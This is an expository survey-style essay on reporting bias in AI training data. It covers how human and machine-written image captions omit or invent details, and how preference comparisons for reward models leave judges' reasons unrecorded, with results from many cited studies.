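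Negation has another problem, because indefinitely many things are absent from any picture. Annotators told to mention something absent must choose what to mention, and many choices would be useless for training. If one kitchen photograph in 1,000 contains a parrot, a model that always outputs "no parrot" is right 99.9% of the time without using the image. The image can provide at most 0.011 bits of information per photograph, on average, about whether there is a parrot. If half of all park photographs contain a dog, the image provides a full bit about whether there is a dog.

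When nobody tells them what to negate, people tend to mention absences that matter. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, van Miltenburg (2016) examines the negations in Flickr30K and notes that speakers often use them when something differs from what they expected. In *Cross-linguistic differences*, writers in all three languages described a man with two prosthetic legs as having no legs. Such captions are informative but rare, because most pictures contain nothing unexpected. They also leave out ordinary absences, such as the lack of a dog in a park.

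PixMo includes a more systematic record of absence. In a separate task, annotators named something in a picture and then pointed to every instance of it. Deitke and colleagues added about 359,000 cases in which the named thing isn't there, alongside nearly 2 million in which it is. When a caption doesn't mention something, it may still be in the picture, but these records show whether each named thing is there. Someone or something still has to choose what to name, and if the absent things are implausible, a model could learn to guess the answer.

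### Giving writers a reason

Another approach is to give annotators a task in which the information they usually omit is useful, so the instructions don't have to ask for it explicitly. Kamath and colleagues propose looking for such tasks, and a few datasets already use them.

For *Image Retrieval from Contextual Descriptions* (2022), workers saw a set of very similar images, often frames from the same video, and described one so that a reader could pick it out. In samples that the researchers checked by hand, 17.9% of the descriptions contained negation, 15.0% referred to time, and 48.5% gave a quantity. One worker wrote that a spoon is not moving any of the food. This is worth saying only if the spoon moves food in another frame, so which absences workers mention depends on the other images. Without near-identical pairs like these in a batch, a contrastive model also gets little training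 pressure to learn what "not" means.

The effect depends heavily on how the images differ. For sets of separate photographs, negation fell to 6.1% and time to 4.1%, though the second figure seems to represent two descriptions out of 49, so it is very rough. Both are far below the 52% and 44% that direct requests produced, but the studies used different pictures and definitions. The task also creates omissions, because workers only had to write enough to identify the right image, and mentioning a bicycle won't help the reader if every image contains one.

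*Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) uses a different game, which rules out the obvious answer. Workers named the most important thing about a picture in a word or short phrase, and then others did the same without using a tag that earlier workers had given. Fewer than 1% repeated the forbidden tag. Repeating this process would gradually show what people consider less important, without a designer having to list it first. But about 80% of the answers were single words, which can't convey much about position or time.

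Writers have a reason to be thorough when they describe a picture to somebody who can't see it. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) quotes the instructions for Crossmodal, the multilingual dataset that Ye and colleagues analysed. The instructions told writers to imagine a visually impaired friend. But the friend has no particular question, so the writer still has to guess what would interest the friend.

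*Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* (2025) sets a stricter task, in which one person writes a caption and another uses it to recreate the picture with an image generator. This gives the writer good reason to say how many cups there are and where they stand. But an image generator given "bananas on a table" will probably make the bananas yellow, so the writer still has little reason to mention their colour.

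## Replacing human captions with machine-written ones

People can write captions that include what they usually omit, but not for billions of pictures. Models are much faster. In a project described in *Institutional Books* (2026), a model captioned 18.5 million visual elements from digitised books in just under seven days.

Many developers therefore use recaptioning, which replaces or supplements human captions with captions written by a model. This restores much of the detail people omit about how things look and some of what they omit about number. It helps less with position, and the new captions rarely mention time or absence unless the model is prompted to include them. Recaptioning also removes names, which a model often can't work out from the picture.

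### The captioner behind DALL-E 3

The best-known early example is DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, argue that people who caption pictures describe the main subject and leave out four kinds of detail:

- background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen
- where things are and how many there are
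- ordinary colours and sizes
- text that is visible in the picture

Alt-text often doesn't describe the image at all. For example, the alt-text for one picture of a bathtub is "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

Their captioner is a language model that predicts each word of a caption from the words before it and from CLIP's numerical summary of the picture. They first trained it on their existing pictures and captions. It captioned well but left out details, just as the human writers did.

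Imitating human captions can make omissions worse. Suppose people mention the bicycle in 40% of captions for a certain kind of street scene. A captioner that learns this frequency perfectly and always gives the most likely answer will never mention the bicycle. If people mention it 60% of the time, the captioner will always mention it. Betker and colleagues likewise think of recaptioning as a kind of averaging.

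"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" trained its captioner further on a small set of examples that described only the main subject, to produce short captions. It then repeated this with long examples that also covered the background, visible text, style and colours. For an image of a bathtub, the short caption is "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The long one adds three hanging lights, a window and a potted plant.

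"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" compares three image generators that differed only in their training captions. One was trained only on human captions, one on 95% short machine-written captions, and one on 95% long machine-written captions. CLIP then scored how well 50,000 images from each generator matched their prompts. When the prompts were human captions, both generators trained on machine-written captions scored slightly higher than the one trained on human captions. When the prompts were long machine-written captions, their advantage was much larger. A separate test compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long captions. Results improved with each increase, and the researchers stopped training on the 65% mixture halfway through because it was so far behind. DALL-E 3 was trained on the 95% mixture.

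They kept some human captions because a captioning model's output has patterns that are hard to spot. For example, the captions might all start with "a" or have a similar length, and a generator trained only on them would handle other prompts badly.

Because CLIP mostly ignores "not" and can barely tell left from right, its scores could rise without any improvement in negation or left-right position. In other tests, the researchers used a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and found it no better than chance at judging whether a picture showed the right number of objects.

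### One hundred human captions

Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, tested the same idea on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with a better control. They note that web guidelines ask for alt-text that conveys a picture's purpose, not necessarily a literal description. The alt-text for a portrait might name the sitter and the photographer but omit the clothes and background, even though an image generator has to learn what the picture looks like.

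The researchers collected two human-written captions, one short and one more detailed, for each of 100 pictures and used them to fine-tune PaLI, a captioning model. They used the fine-tuned model to recaption 10 million photographs from LAION, then trained Stable Diffusion further on those photographs with the new captions. As a control, they gave another copy of Stable Diffusion the same amount of training on the same photographs with the original alt-text.

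| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | More training, alt-text | More training, new captions | Real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images that follow a COCO prompt | 29.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% | – |
| Images that follow a harder prompt | 15.6% | 13.2% | 22.1% | – |
| Counting error (lower is better) | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Position score | 57.6 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 100 |

People judged the images in the first two rows. On COCO prompts, the success rate rose from 29.25% to 48.06%, and the control shows that most of this gain came from the captions. The original model tended to arrange objects in the usual way. When asked for a pizza near a pineapple, it put the pineapple on the pizza, while the retrained model put it beside the pizza.

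The last two rows are automatic measurements, so they are rougher. The new captions seem to have helped more with counting than with position. The retrained model closed about 31% of the gap to real photographs in counting, but only about 11% in position.

### Filling in what the user leaves out

Users of image generators also leave out the obvious, which is a problem for a generator trained on long captions. OpenAI addressed this by having GPT-4 expand each prompt. It turned "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a description of a large bird swooping over a sunlit field towards a scarecrow in tattered clothes.

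On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, expanding the prompts this way raised the share of correct DALL-E 3 images from 70.4% to 81.0%. The automated judge compared each image with only the original prompt, so matching the added details did not in itself raise the score. The same expanded prompts added only 3.4 points for DALL-E 2 and 4.2 for Stable Diffusion XL, so a generator seems to benefit most when its prompts resemble its training captions.

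Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, found a similar dependence on prompt length. They used FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower scores are better. With COCO's short captions as prompts, a generator trained only on machine-written captions scored 37.6, worse than one trained only on web captions, which scored 32.5. With longer machine-written prompts, the generator trained on machine-written captions scored 27.8 and the one trained on web captions scored 36.2.

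Expanding a prompt also means choosing details that the user left open. OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4 included a worked example in which "a man holding a sword" becomes "a pale figure with long white hair". *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) introduces a benchmark to test whether expansion adds assumptions about gender, age or ethnicity. It generates ten images for each prompt, and the prompts range from a bare occupation, such as "a botanist", to versions that a language model has expanded.

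### Captions in newer image generators

Developers of image generators still used machine-written captions in 2025 and 2026, but many wanted more variety than DALL-E 3's two kinds. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a system with five kinds of caption per picture, including long descriptions, short ones, lists of tags and imitations of users' brief prompts. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, keeps the original web caption alongside captions from four models. *i1* (2026) finds that giving each picture several captions helps more when there are fewer pictures.

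Some developers also give the captioner the text that came with the picture, so that it can name things it wouldn't recognise. *Z-Image* reports that this greatly reduces errors in naming public figures, landmarks and events. In *Institutional Books*, however, the captioner sometimes summarised the surrounding page when it couldn't tell what a picture showed. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) uses CLIP to score how well the original captions match their pictures. It keeps good matches, replaces poor ones, and has a model improve those in between with the original text as context. A correct "left of" or "no" probably does little to raise a caption's CLIP score.

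The instructions given to captioners cover some of the usual omissions but not others. *Lens* (2026) prints a prompt for its pre-training pictures that calls for the main objects, their attributes, their relationships and "possibly" their number. The captioner must copy any text in the picture but must not mention when there is none. The ban on mentioning absent text presumably keeps pointless remarks out of captions, but it also removes a kind of negation that a machine could supply easily and accurately. The prompt in *Pristine Models* (2026) requires position and visible motion, but restricts the captioner to what is clearly visible. *Z-Image* also excludes anything that can't be observed. These limits probably have much the same effect as COCO's rule against describing the past or future.

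Recaptioning can also produce captions that mention things missing from the training image. Image generators often train on square crops, and *i1* points out that a captioner shown the whole picture may describe something that the crop removes, such as a bicycle. *i1* cites a suggestion that such mismatches may be one reason generators draw partial objects.

### How many captions to replace

Replacing every caption can seriously harm models that interpret pictures. Li and colleagues recaptioned about 1.3 billion web images, prompting their model to be as descriptive as possible. The new captions averaged about 49 words, compared with 10 for the originals. They then trained contrastive models by pairing each picture with either its original caption or the new one, chosen at random in a fixed proportion.

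They tested the models on classification, where a model has to pick the right label for an ImageNet picture from 1,000 class names, and on search, where it has to rank the right COCO picture first for a given caption.

| Share of machine-written captions | Classification | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 69.7 | 37.7 |
| 20% | 69.2 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 42.7 |
| 80% | 62.5 | 41.4 |
| 90% | 58.4 | 40.5 |
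| 100% | 36.0 | 34.1 |

Training on a mixture of original and machine-written captions gave the best search results, but classification was best with only the original captions. Most of the drop in classification accuracy came when the share of original captions fell from 10% to zero, which lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 36.0%. Li and colleagues used 20% machine-written captions for most of their later experiments, though a model with a larger text encoder could use about 40% with little loss.

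Apple's *VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tries to combine machine-written captions and alt-text in a single sentence. One model describes the picture in under 20 words, and a language model merges this description with the alt-text. For a picture of a house, "112 Lafayette Dr." becomes a sentence about a white roof, a front porch and a garden at that address. With 12 million pictures, a model trained on the merged captions alone scored 21.0 on classification, compared with 31.1 for alt-text alone and 37.5 for alternating between the two. With 200 million pictures, alternating raised the score for search on COCO from 35.0 to 48.4, but the classification score only from 63.7 to 64.6.

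Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HQ-CLIP*, simplified this by giving one model both the picture and its alt-text and telling it to trust the picture if the two conflict. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 examples and trained a much smaller model to imitate them. In tests with 14.7 million pictures, the classification score rose from 37.6 with only original captions to 40.9 when half were machine-written, then fell to 35.3 when all were. The average score on search tasks was highest, at 37.3, when 75% of captions were machine-written, compared with 28.6 when none were.

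Full replacement therefore lowered classification scores by 2.3 points for Wei and colleagues and by 33.7 for Li and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that Wei and colleagues' captioner saw the alt-text and could copy names from it. But they also trained on short pieces of the new captions instead of whole ones, and their experiment was much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

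### The western kingbird

Li and colleagues show examples of what recaptioning removes. One original caption reads "Western Kingbird", and its replacement describes a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch. Eldora Speedway in Ohio becomes a dirt track with racing cars, and a Florida beach loses its name. The new captions describe these pictures in much more detail, but a model can't learn from them what a western kingbird is. A name survives if it is legible in the picture. The original caption for one café misspells Van Gogh, and the new one spells it correctly because the name is on the sign.

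Human captions often leave out what any viewer could see, while a model that works only from the picture tends to leave out facts the picture doesn't show, such as the name of a racetrack.

A test of matching photographs of the same person suggests that losing names from captions can also affect a model's visual skills. When trained on 200 million pictures, VeCLIP scored 48.5 on this test, compared with 56.5 for an ordinary CLIP model. A model can learn that two different-looking photographs show the same person if their alt-text names the actor, but not if it says "a man in a suit". However, VeCLIP scored only 0.6 points lower than CLIP on a similar test with landmarks, whose names recaptioning can also remove, and 10.5 points higher on sketches. Lost names are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the result on faces.

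Merging captions doesn't preserve every name, either. The alt-text for one picture in the VeCLIP paper advertises a flat to rent in Croydon, but the merged caption describes only the bedroom. The language model also refused to rewrite some alt-text with violent or illegal content. The pipeline then used only the description of the picture, so information about those subjects was more likely to be lost.

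### Lost names or just longer sentences?

A simpler explanation for the falling classification scores could be that ImageNet tests usually put each class name in a short phrase such as "a photo of a kingbird", which looks nothing like a 50-word description. *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (Lai, Saveris and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained the same contrastive model on different kinds of caption for about 300 million web pictures. The last column shows accuracy after they trained a simple classifier on the model's output, using ImageNet's own labels.

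| Training captions | Search on COCO | Classification by name | With a trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alt-text | 37.0 | 65.7 | 78.3 |
| Short machine-written | 35.2 | 49.1 | – |
| Long machine-written | 29.0 | 27.3 | 75.7 |
| Long, merged with alt-text | 34.8 | 39.0 | 75.5 |
| Short, plus separate alt-text | 48.1 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
| Long, plus separate alt-text | 46.1 | 66.2 | 80.0 |

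Long machine-written captions lowered accuracy by 38.4 points when the model classified images by name, but by only 2.6 points with the trained classifier. The model could still distinguish most of the categories visually. It mainly lacked the connection between images and the short phrases that name what they show.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Shortening the machine-written captions raised classification by 21.8 points, which suggests that length and style matter. Merging alt-text into the long captions, which added names without shortening them, raised it by 11.7 points. Lai and colleagues also counted the distinct entities in captions for 17,500 pictures and found more in the alt-text than in any machine-written version.

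Separate captions worked better than merged ones. With separate captions, a picture is sometimes labelled "Western Kingbird" and sometimes "a small grey and yellow bird", so the model has to learn both. If both are in the same caption, either may be enough to identify the picture, so the model need not learn the other. Li and colleagues got 43.3% on classification when they joined the two captions end to end, compared with 67.2% for an even mixture of separate captions. In a related result from Wei and colleagues, whole machine-written descriptions gave the lowest training loss but the worst classification.

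Lai and colleagues' contrastive models performed best when alt-text made up around 40–50% of their training captions. Generative models that answer questions about pictures needed it less. After fine-tuning, such a model averaged 58.7 with very detailed machine-written captions alone, 58.2 with alt-text added to them, and 57.6 with alt-text alone. These models include a language model already trained on a great deal of text, which may be why they depend less on captions for names.

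### Is the omission repaired or passed on?

Recaptioning considerably improves how well models learn appearance. When Li and colleagues added the new captions, their models' accuracy at matching attributes to objects rose from 57.1% to 66.4%. NegCLIP's specially designed hard negatives gave a similar improvement.

Results for number and position come from Lai and colleagues, who trained an image generator on different captions and scored it on short prompts that asked for a certain colour, number or arrangement of objects.

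| Training captions | Colour | Number | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alt-text | 78.5 | 58.3 | 17.4 |
| Short machine-written | 80.4 | 68.9 | 18.6 |
| Long machine-written | 79.8 | 67.7 | 13.8 |
| Long, plus separate alt-text | 79.0 | 68.9 | 21.4 |

Every kind of machine-written caption improved the score for number by about ten points. The score for position improved by at most four points, and the long captions alone lowered it. Segalis and colleagues also found more improvement on number than on position. *HQ-CLIP* reports a similar weakness for relations between objects. Adding its machine-written captions raised a contrastive model's accuracy on attributes from 54.2% to 59.8%, but accuracy on relations fell from 53.2% to 52.4%, which is close to chance.

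DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases like "to the left of." The likely cause, according to Betker and colleagues, is that their captioner is unreliable at describing where things are. Its captions mention position more often than human-written ones, but the information is poor. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be on either side of a plate. A caption that is always right about the side supplies one bit of information. A caption that is right 80% of the time supplies only 0.28 bits on average, and one that is right 60% of the time supplies 0.03. At 60%, it would take more than 30 captions to supply as much information as one that is always right.

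The training data for LLaVA-1.5, much of which GPT-4 wrote, contain errors of this kind. The instructions called for the number of objects and their relative positions, and words for both were common. But when Kamath and colleagues checked samples by hand, about half of the number words and a fifth of the position words didn't correctly describe something visible. Nearly all of those in COCO's human captions did. Many of the errors were plain mistakes, such as "left of" for something on the right. Kamath and colleagues think human annotators given the same instructions would have produced more correct mentions.

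The instructions didn't ask for time or absence, which stayed rare, at 0.6% and 1.4% of texts. Negation is still more common than in COCO's captions, but LLaVA's data include conversations and reasoning questions, which give more reason to use "not". Kamath and colleagues conclude that language models have their own reporting bias because they learned mostly from human writing, and that instructions matter as much for them as for people. A model that is weak at position because of its training captions will also write poor captions for the next model.

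This cycle can be avoided for negation. The machine-written captions that improved CLIP in Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments were full of negation because the researchers deliberately added what was absent from the images, instead of leaving a captioner to decide whether to mention it.

### Invented details

Human caption writers mostly leave things out, while captioning models also add details that aren't in the image. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often made up a species for botanical drawings, even when the correct name was written in the picture. With birds, it either invented a species or gave none. They report that, as a result, DALL-E 3 is unreliable at drawing particular species.

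The examples in these papers contain other likely inventions. One jar in the DALL-E 3 paper holds rhubarb liqueur according to the short caption, but rhubarb waiting to be pickled according to the long one. A motorcycle in Segalis and colleagues' paper is a Ducati in the alt-text but a Benelli in their model's short caption.

Better captioners haven't solved the problem. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026) still lists invented details and poor handling of relations among the faults that make captions worse for training image generators. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the invented parts of long captions, which it sorts into ten categories, including number, colour and spatial relation. A benchmark like this checks only the details included in a caption, so it can't detect the omission of a bicycle that is in the picture.

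A captioner's other habits spread in the same way. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found that machine-written captions improved search but made a model worse at classifying videos. The paper suggests that repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the captions, may be the cause, and it used a language model to reword them. *TextTeacher* (2026) warns that a captioner's gender and racial biases could pass through its captions into an image model, where they would be hard to trace. The paper did not measure this effect, but it is plausible. A captioner that shared BLIP's habit of never mentioning white people's race could repeat it across a billion pictures.

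When a captioner invents details, its mention of something also becomes weaker evidence that the thing is present. Suppose a captioner names a certain bird in 90% of the photographs that show it, and wrongly in 1% of photographs of other birds. If half the photographs show that bird, about 99% of the mentions are correct, but if only one in 1,000 does, only about 8% are. Even a small rate of invention can therefore make most mentions of a rare thing wrong, and rare things are also the ones whose names recaptioning tends to remove.

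For rare things, it helps to get the name from another source instead of having the captioner guess. The alt-text may contain the name, and *Pristine Models* gives its captioner the ImageNet label for each picture. Ananth and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise particular characters, and found that using it during captioning made the captions match their pictures significantly better.

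## Preference judgements that do not record the reason

Preference data usually record only which of two or more answers a person preferred, whereas a caption records at least part of what its writer noticed. Somebody reads two chatbot answers, weighs several things at once, and clicks on the answer they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

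Reporting bias is an imperfect analogy for preference judgements made without a stated reason. Caption writers decide what to mention, whereas most preference judges have nowhere to write a reason. The result is similar, though, because several rules can fit the same choices. Researchers who study preference data more often write about hidden context or underspecified feedback.

### From choices to scores

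A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual way to fit one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), and statisticians call the assumption the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

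Only differences between scores count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is harmless, but a worse ambiguity appears if we write the score as a weighted sum of features, such as correctness and length:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂ × (f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + …

If a feature is equal in both answers of every pair, its difference is always zero, so its weight does not affect the model's fit and could be 5, 0 or −5. If two features have equal differences between the answers in every pair, the data determine only the sum of their weights.

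Suppose that in every pair both answers are in the language of the question, but one is correct and the other is wrong, and the correct one is 100 words longer. Judges choose the correct answer 88% of the time. If we measure length in hundreds of words, the weights on correctness and length must add up to 2, but nothing in the judgements determines how to split that total between them.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Correct answer beats a wrong one 100 words shorter | Correct answer beats a wrong one 100 words longer |
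| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The third column describes the training pairs, and all three rows fit them perfectly, so more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help choose between the rows. Many training methods break such ties by preferring small weights, but that preference has nothing to do with the judges' reasons. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the smallest weights (by sum of squares) are 1 and 1. If it is measured in single words, nearly all the credit goes to length, because a weight of only 0.02 per word is enough to explain the choices.

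The weight on using the right language could be anything at all, although every judge would presumably reject an answer in the wrong one.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the rewards that remain equally plausible the feasible set. Adding a different kind of pair would shrink this set. If judges also chose short correct answers over long wrong ones 88% of the time, only the top row would remain. Real reward models are neural networks, not formulas over a short list of features, but they have a similar limitation. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that they support meaningful comparisons only between answers or features connected by similar training comparisons.

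### Reasons, requirements and oversights

In this example, the record omits the judges' reason, which was correctness. It also omits the obvious requirement that an answer be in the right language, because the answers never differed in language. Real data have another gap when a judge picks a flawed answer without noticing the flaw.

Leaving out the judge's reason is the closest case to reporting bias, because the judge knew something relevant that the data don't include. A requirement that doesn't vary between the compared answers has a similar effect. People seldom write that bananas are yellow, and developers seldom ask judges to compare an English answer with an accidental Finnish one, so the data barely contain something that everybody takes for granted. But the cause of this second omission is more like a biased choice of photographs, because it depends on which answers the developer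 offered for comparison.

A judge who misses a flaw has made an error, like an annotator who overlooks a bicycle. Asking judges to explain their preferences could recover reasons they didn't record, but not flaws they missed.

### Why chatbots became wordy

Early models trained on preference data tended to write longer and longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this in 7-billion-parameter models, using three datasets. Only WebGPT contained human comparisons. Stack's labels came from upvotes on technical forums, and RLCD's were synthetic.

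The researchers grouped answers into narrow bands by length in tokens (words or parts of words), then measured how much the reward rose within each band after training. Any remaining increase came from answers getting longer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
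| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Unlike in the worked example, length and quality were not perfectly correlated in these data. WebGPT's judges chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores rose steeply with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length may have been easier to learn than the judges' reasons.

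They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward model. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. This is weak evidence about what people would prefer, because the judges may themselves have been biased toward longer answers.

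One remedy is to discard pairs until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model wrote shorter answers and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard model's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data was right on only 52.6% of test pairs, hardly better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length barely fell.

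In another remedy, the researchers took answers that had lost their original comparisons and made each the winner of a new comparison against a good answer to a different question. This didn't target length, but on WebGPT it cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5%. Two answers to the same question seldom differ in whether they address it, so ordinary comparisons are poor at teaching a model that an answer must do so. The new pairs may have helped because they do differ in this respect.

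### Errors that barely affect a rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what overall ratings capture. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts, mostly by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked each text for ten kinds of error, which the researchers chose partly with Grice's maxims in mind. A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the rating.

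Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, including harmful content and bad grammar, which Hosking and colleagues would normally expect to matter. These four were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of texts. As with the answers that were all in the right language, the texts varied too little to measure how much people cared about these errors.

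The small effect of factual errors could mean that raters didn't mind them or that they didn't notice them. In a second experiment, the researchers had models write in a confident or a cautious style, and checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for confident texts. Confident texts also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers' checks aren't a neutral standard, but raters evidently missed some errors, which explains at least part of why errors had so little effect.

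Comparisons alone can't show whether an annotator was indifferent to a feature or paid it little attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for a model in which attention multiplies the difference in reward. In that model, a reward difference of 1 with full attention produces exactly the same choices as a difference of 4 with a quarter of the attention. The paper concludes that a larger reward model, a statistical prior or additional passively collected comparisons can't resolve the ambiguity without some restriction that separates attention from reward. Captions are ambiguous in a similar way, because a caption that omits an object doesn't show whether the object was absent or just not mentioned.

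Stronger assumptions about how the text arises can add information that the choices lack. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that intended and spurious factors jointly generate the text. They prove that the intended factors are then identifiable, and report that a method based on this result makes reward models more robust.

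### Whose reason, and which question?

Judges also differ from one another. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would prefer other content.

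Suppose that 80 of 100 students lose 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 gain 10 each. Mentioning it is better by 120 units overall, but loses 80% of the comparisons. If the 20 students gained only 2 units each, leaving it out would be better by 40 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't recover the average benefit when context is hidden. Standard training instead ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives on average, a voting rule called the Borda count.

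Researchers found a real case in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the other half, they chose the less harmful one. When developers combine the two halves, they lose the record of which criterion the raters used. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

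| Training comparisons | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. Answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other should get a wide range, even though the data doesn't record which standard the raters used. Judging every answer by the bottom of its range therefore penalises these answers. In the better of two versions, this lowered the jailbreak figure to 13.4% while keeping accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

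Annotators may have no stable reason for some judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up a preference on the spot. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If an annotator made up a preference, asking for the reason might only produce another made-up answer.

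### What seven datasets can and can't measure

Most of this work starts from a feature researchers already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features automatically. They separate measurable preferences, which concern features that differ between the two answers, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict the choice. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset can't measure a preference between secular and traditional values.

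Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recurring patterns, then picks out features of the difference, and a language model describes each one in words. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. Across seven datasets, these features provided about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved. Some of the associations are surprising:

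| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

The first row shows how a missing reason can mislead. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators probably objected to its irrelevance. They are unlikely to have objected out of a general dislike of environmentalism, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But the data also fit the rule that sustainability is bad, and a reward model that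 learns this rule would mark down good answers to questions about the environment.

What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how developers generate the answers. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any judgements.

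Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down their reasons, which were not part of the method's input. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features that the method found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four random features that it had not found there. The features therefore capture some of the real reasons, but far from all. People also describe their own reasoning imperfectly, so not every mismatch is an error by the method.

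Many of the refusals that lost comparisons on LMArena were correct responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these data picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, which raised the score to 46.2% without measurable harm to other skills. In this case, the annotators' preferences were recorded accurately but the developers overruled them, so this remedy requires developers to decide which preferences are wrong.

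### Asking judges what mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect the reason along with the choice. A judge compares two mushrooms, says which is better overall and on each feature, and describes which features mattered. The method assumes that any feature the judge leaves out is irrelevant, and creates extra training pairs by swapping its values.

In the worked example, a judge prefers a long correct answer to a short wrong one. If the judge gives correctness as the reason, swapping the lengths adds the comparison the data need, in which a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one.

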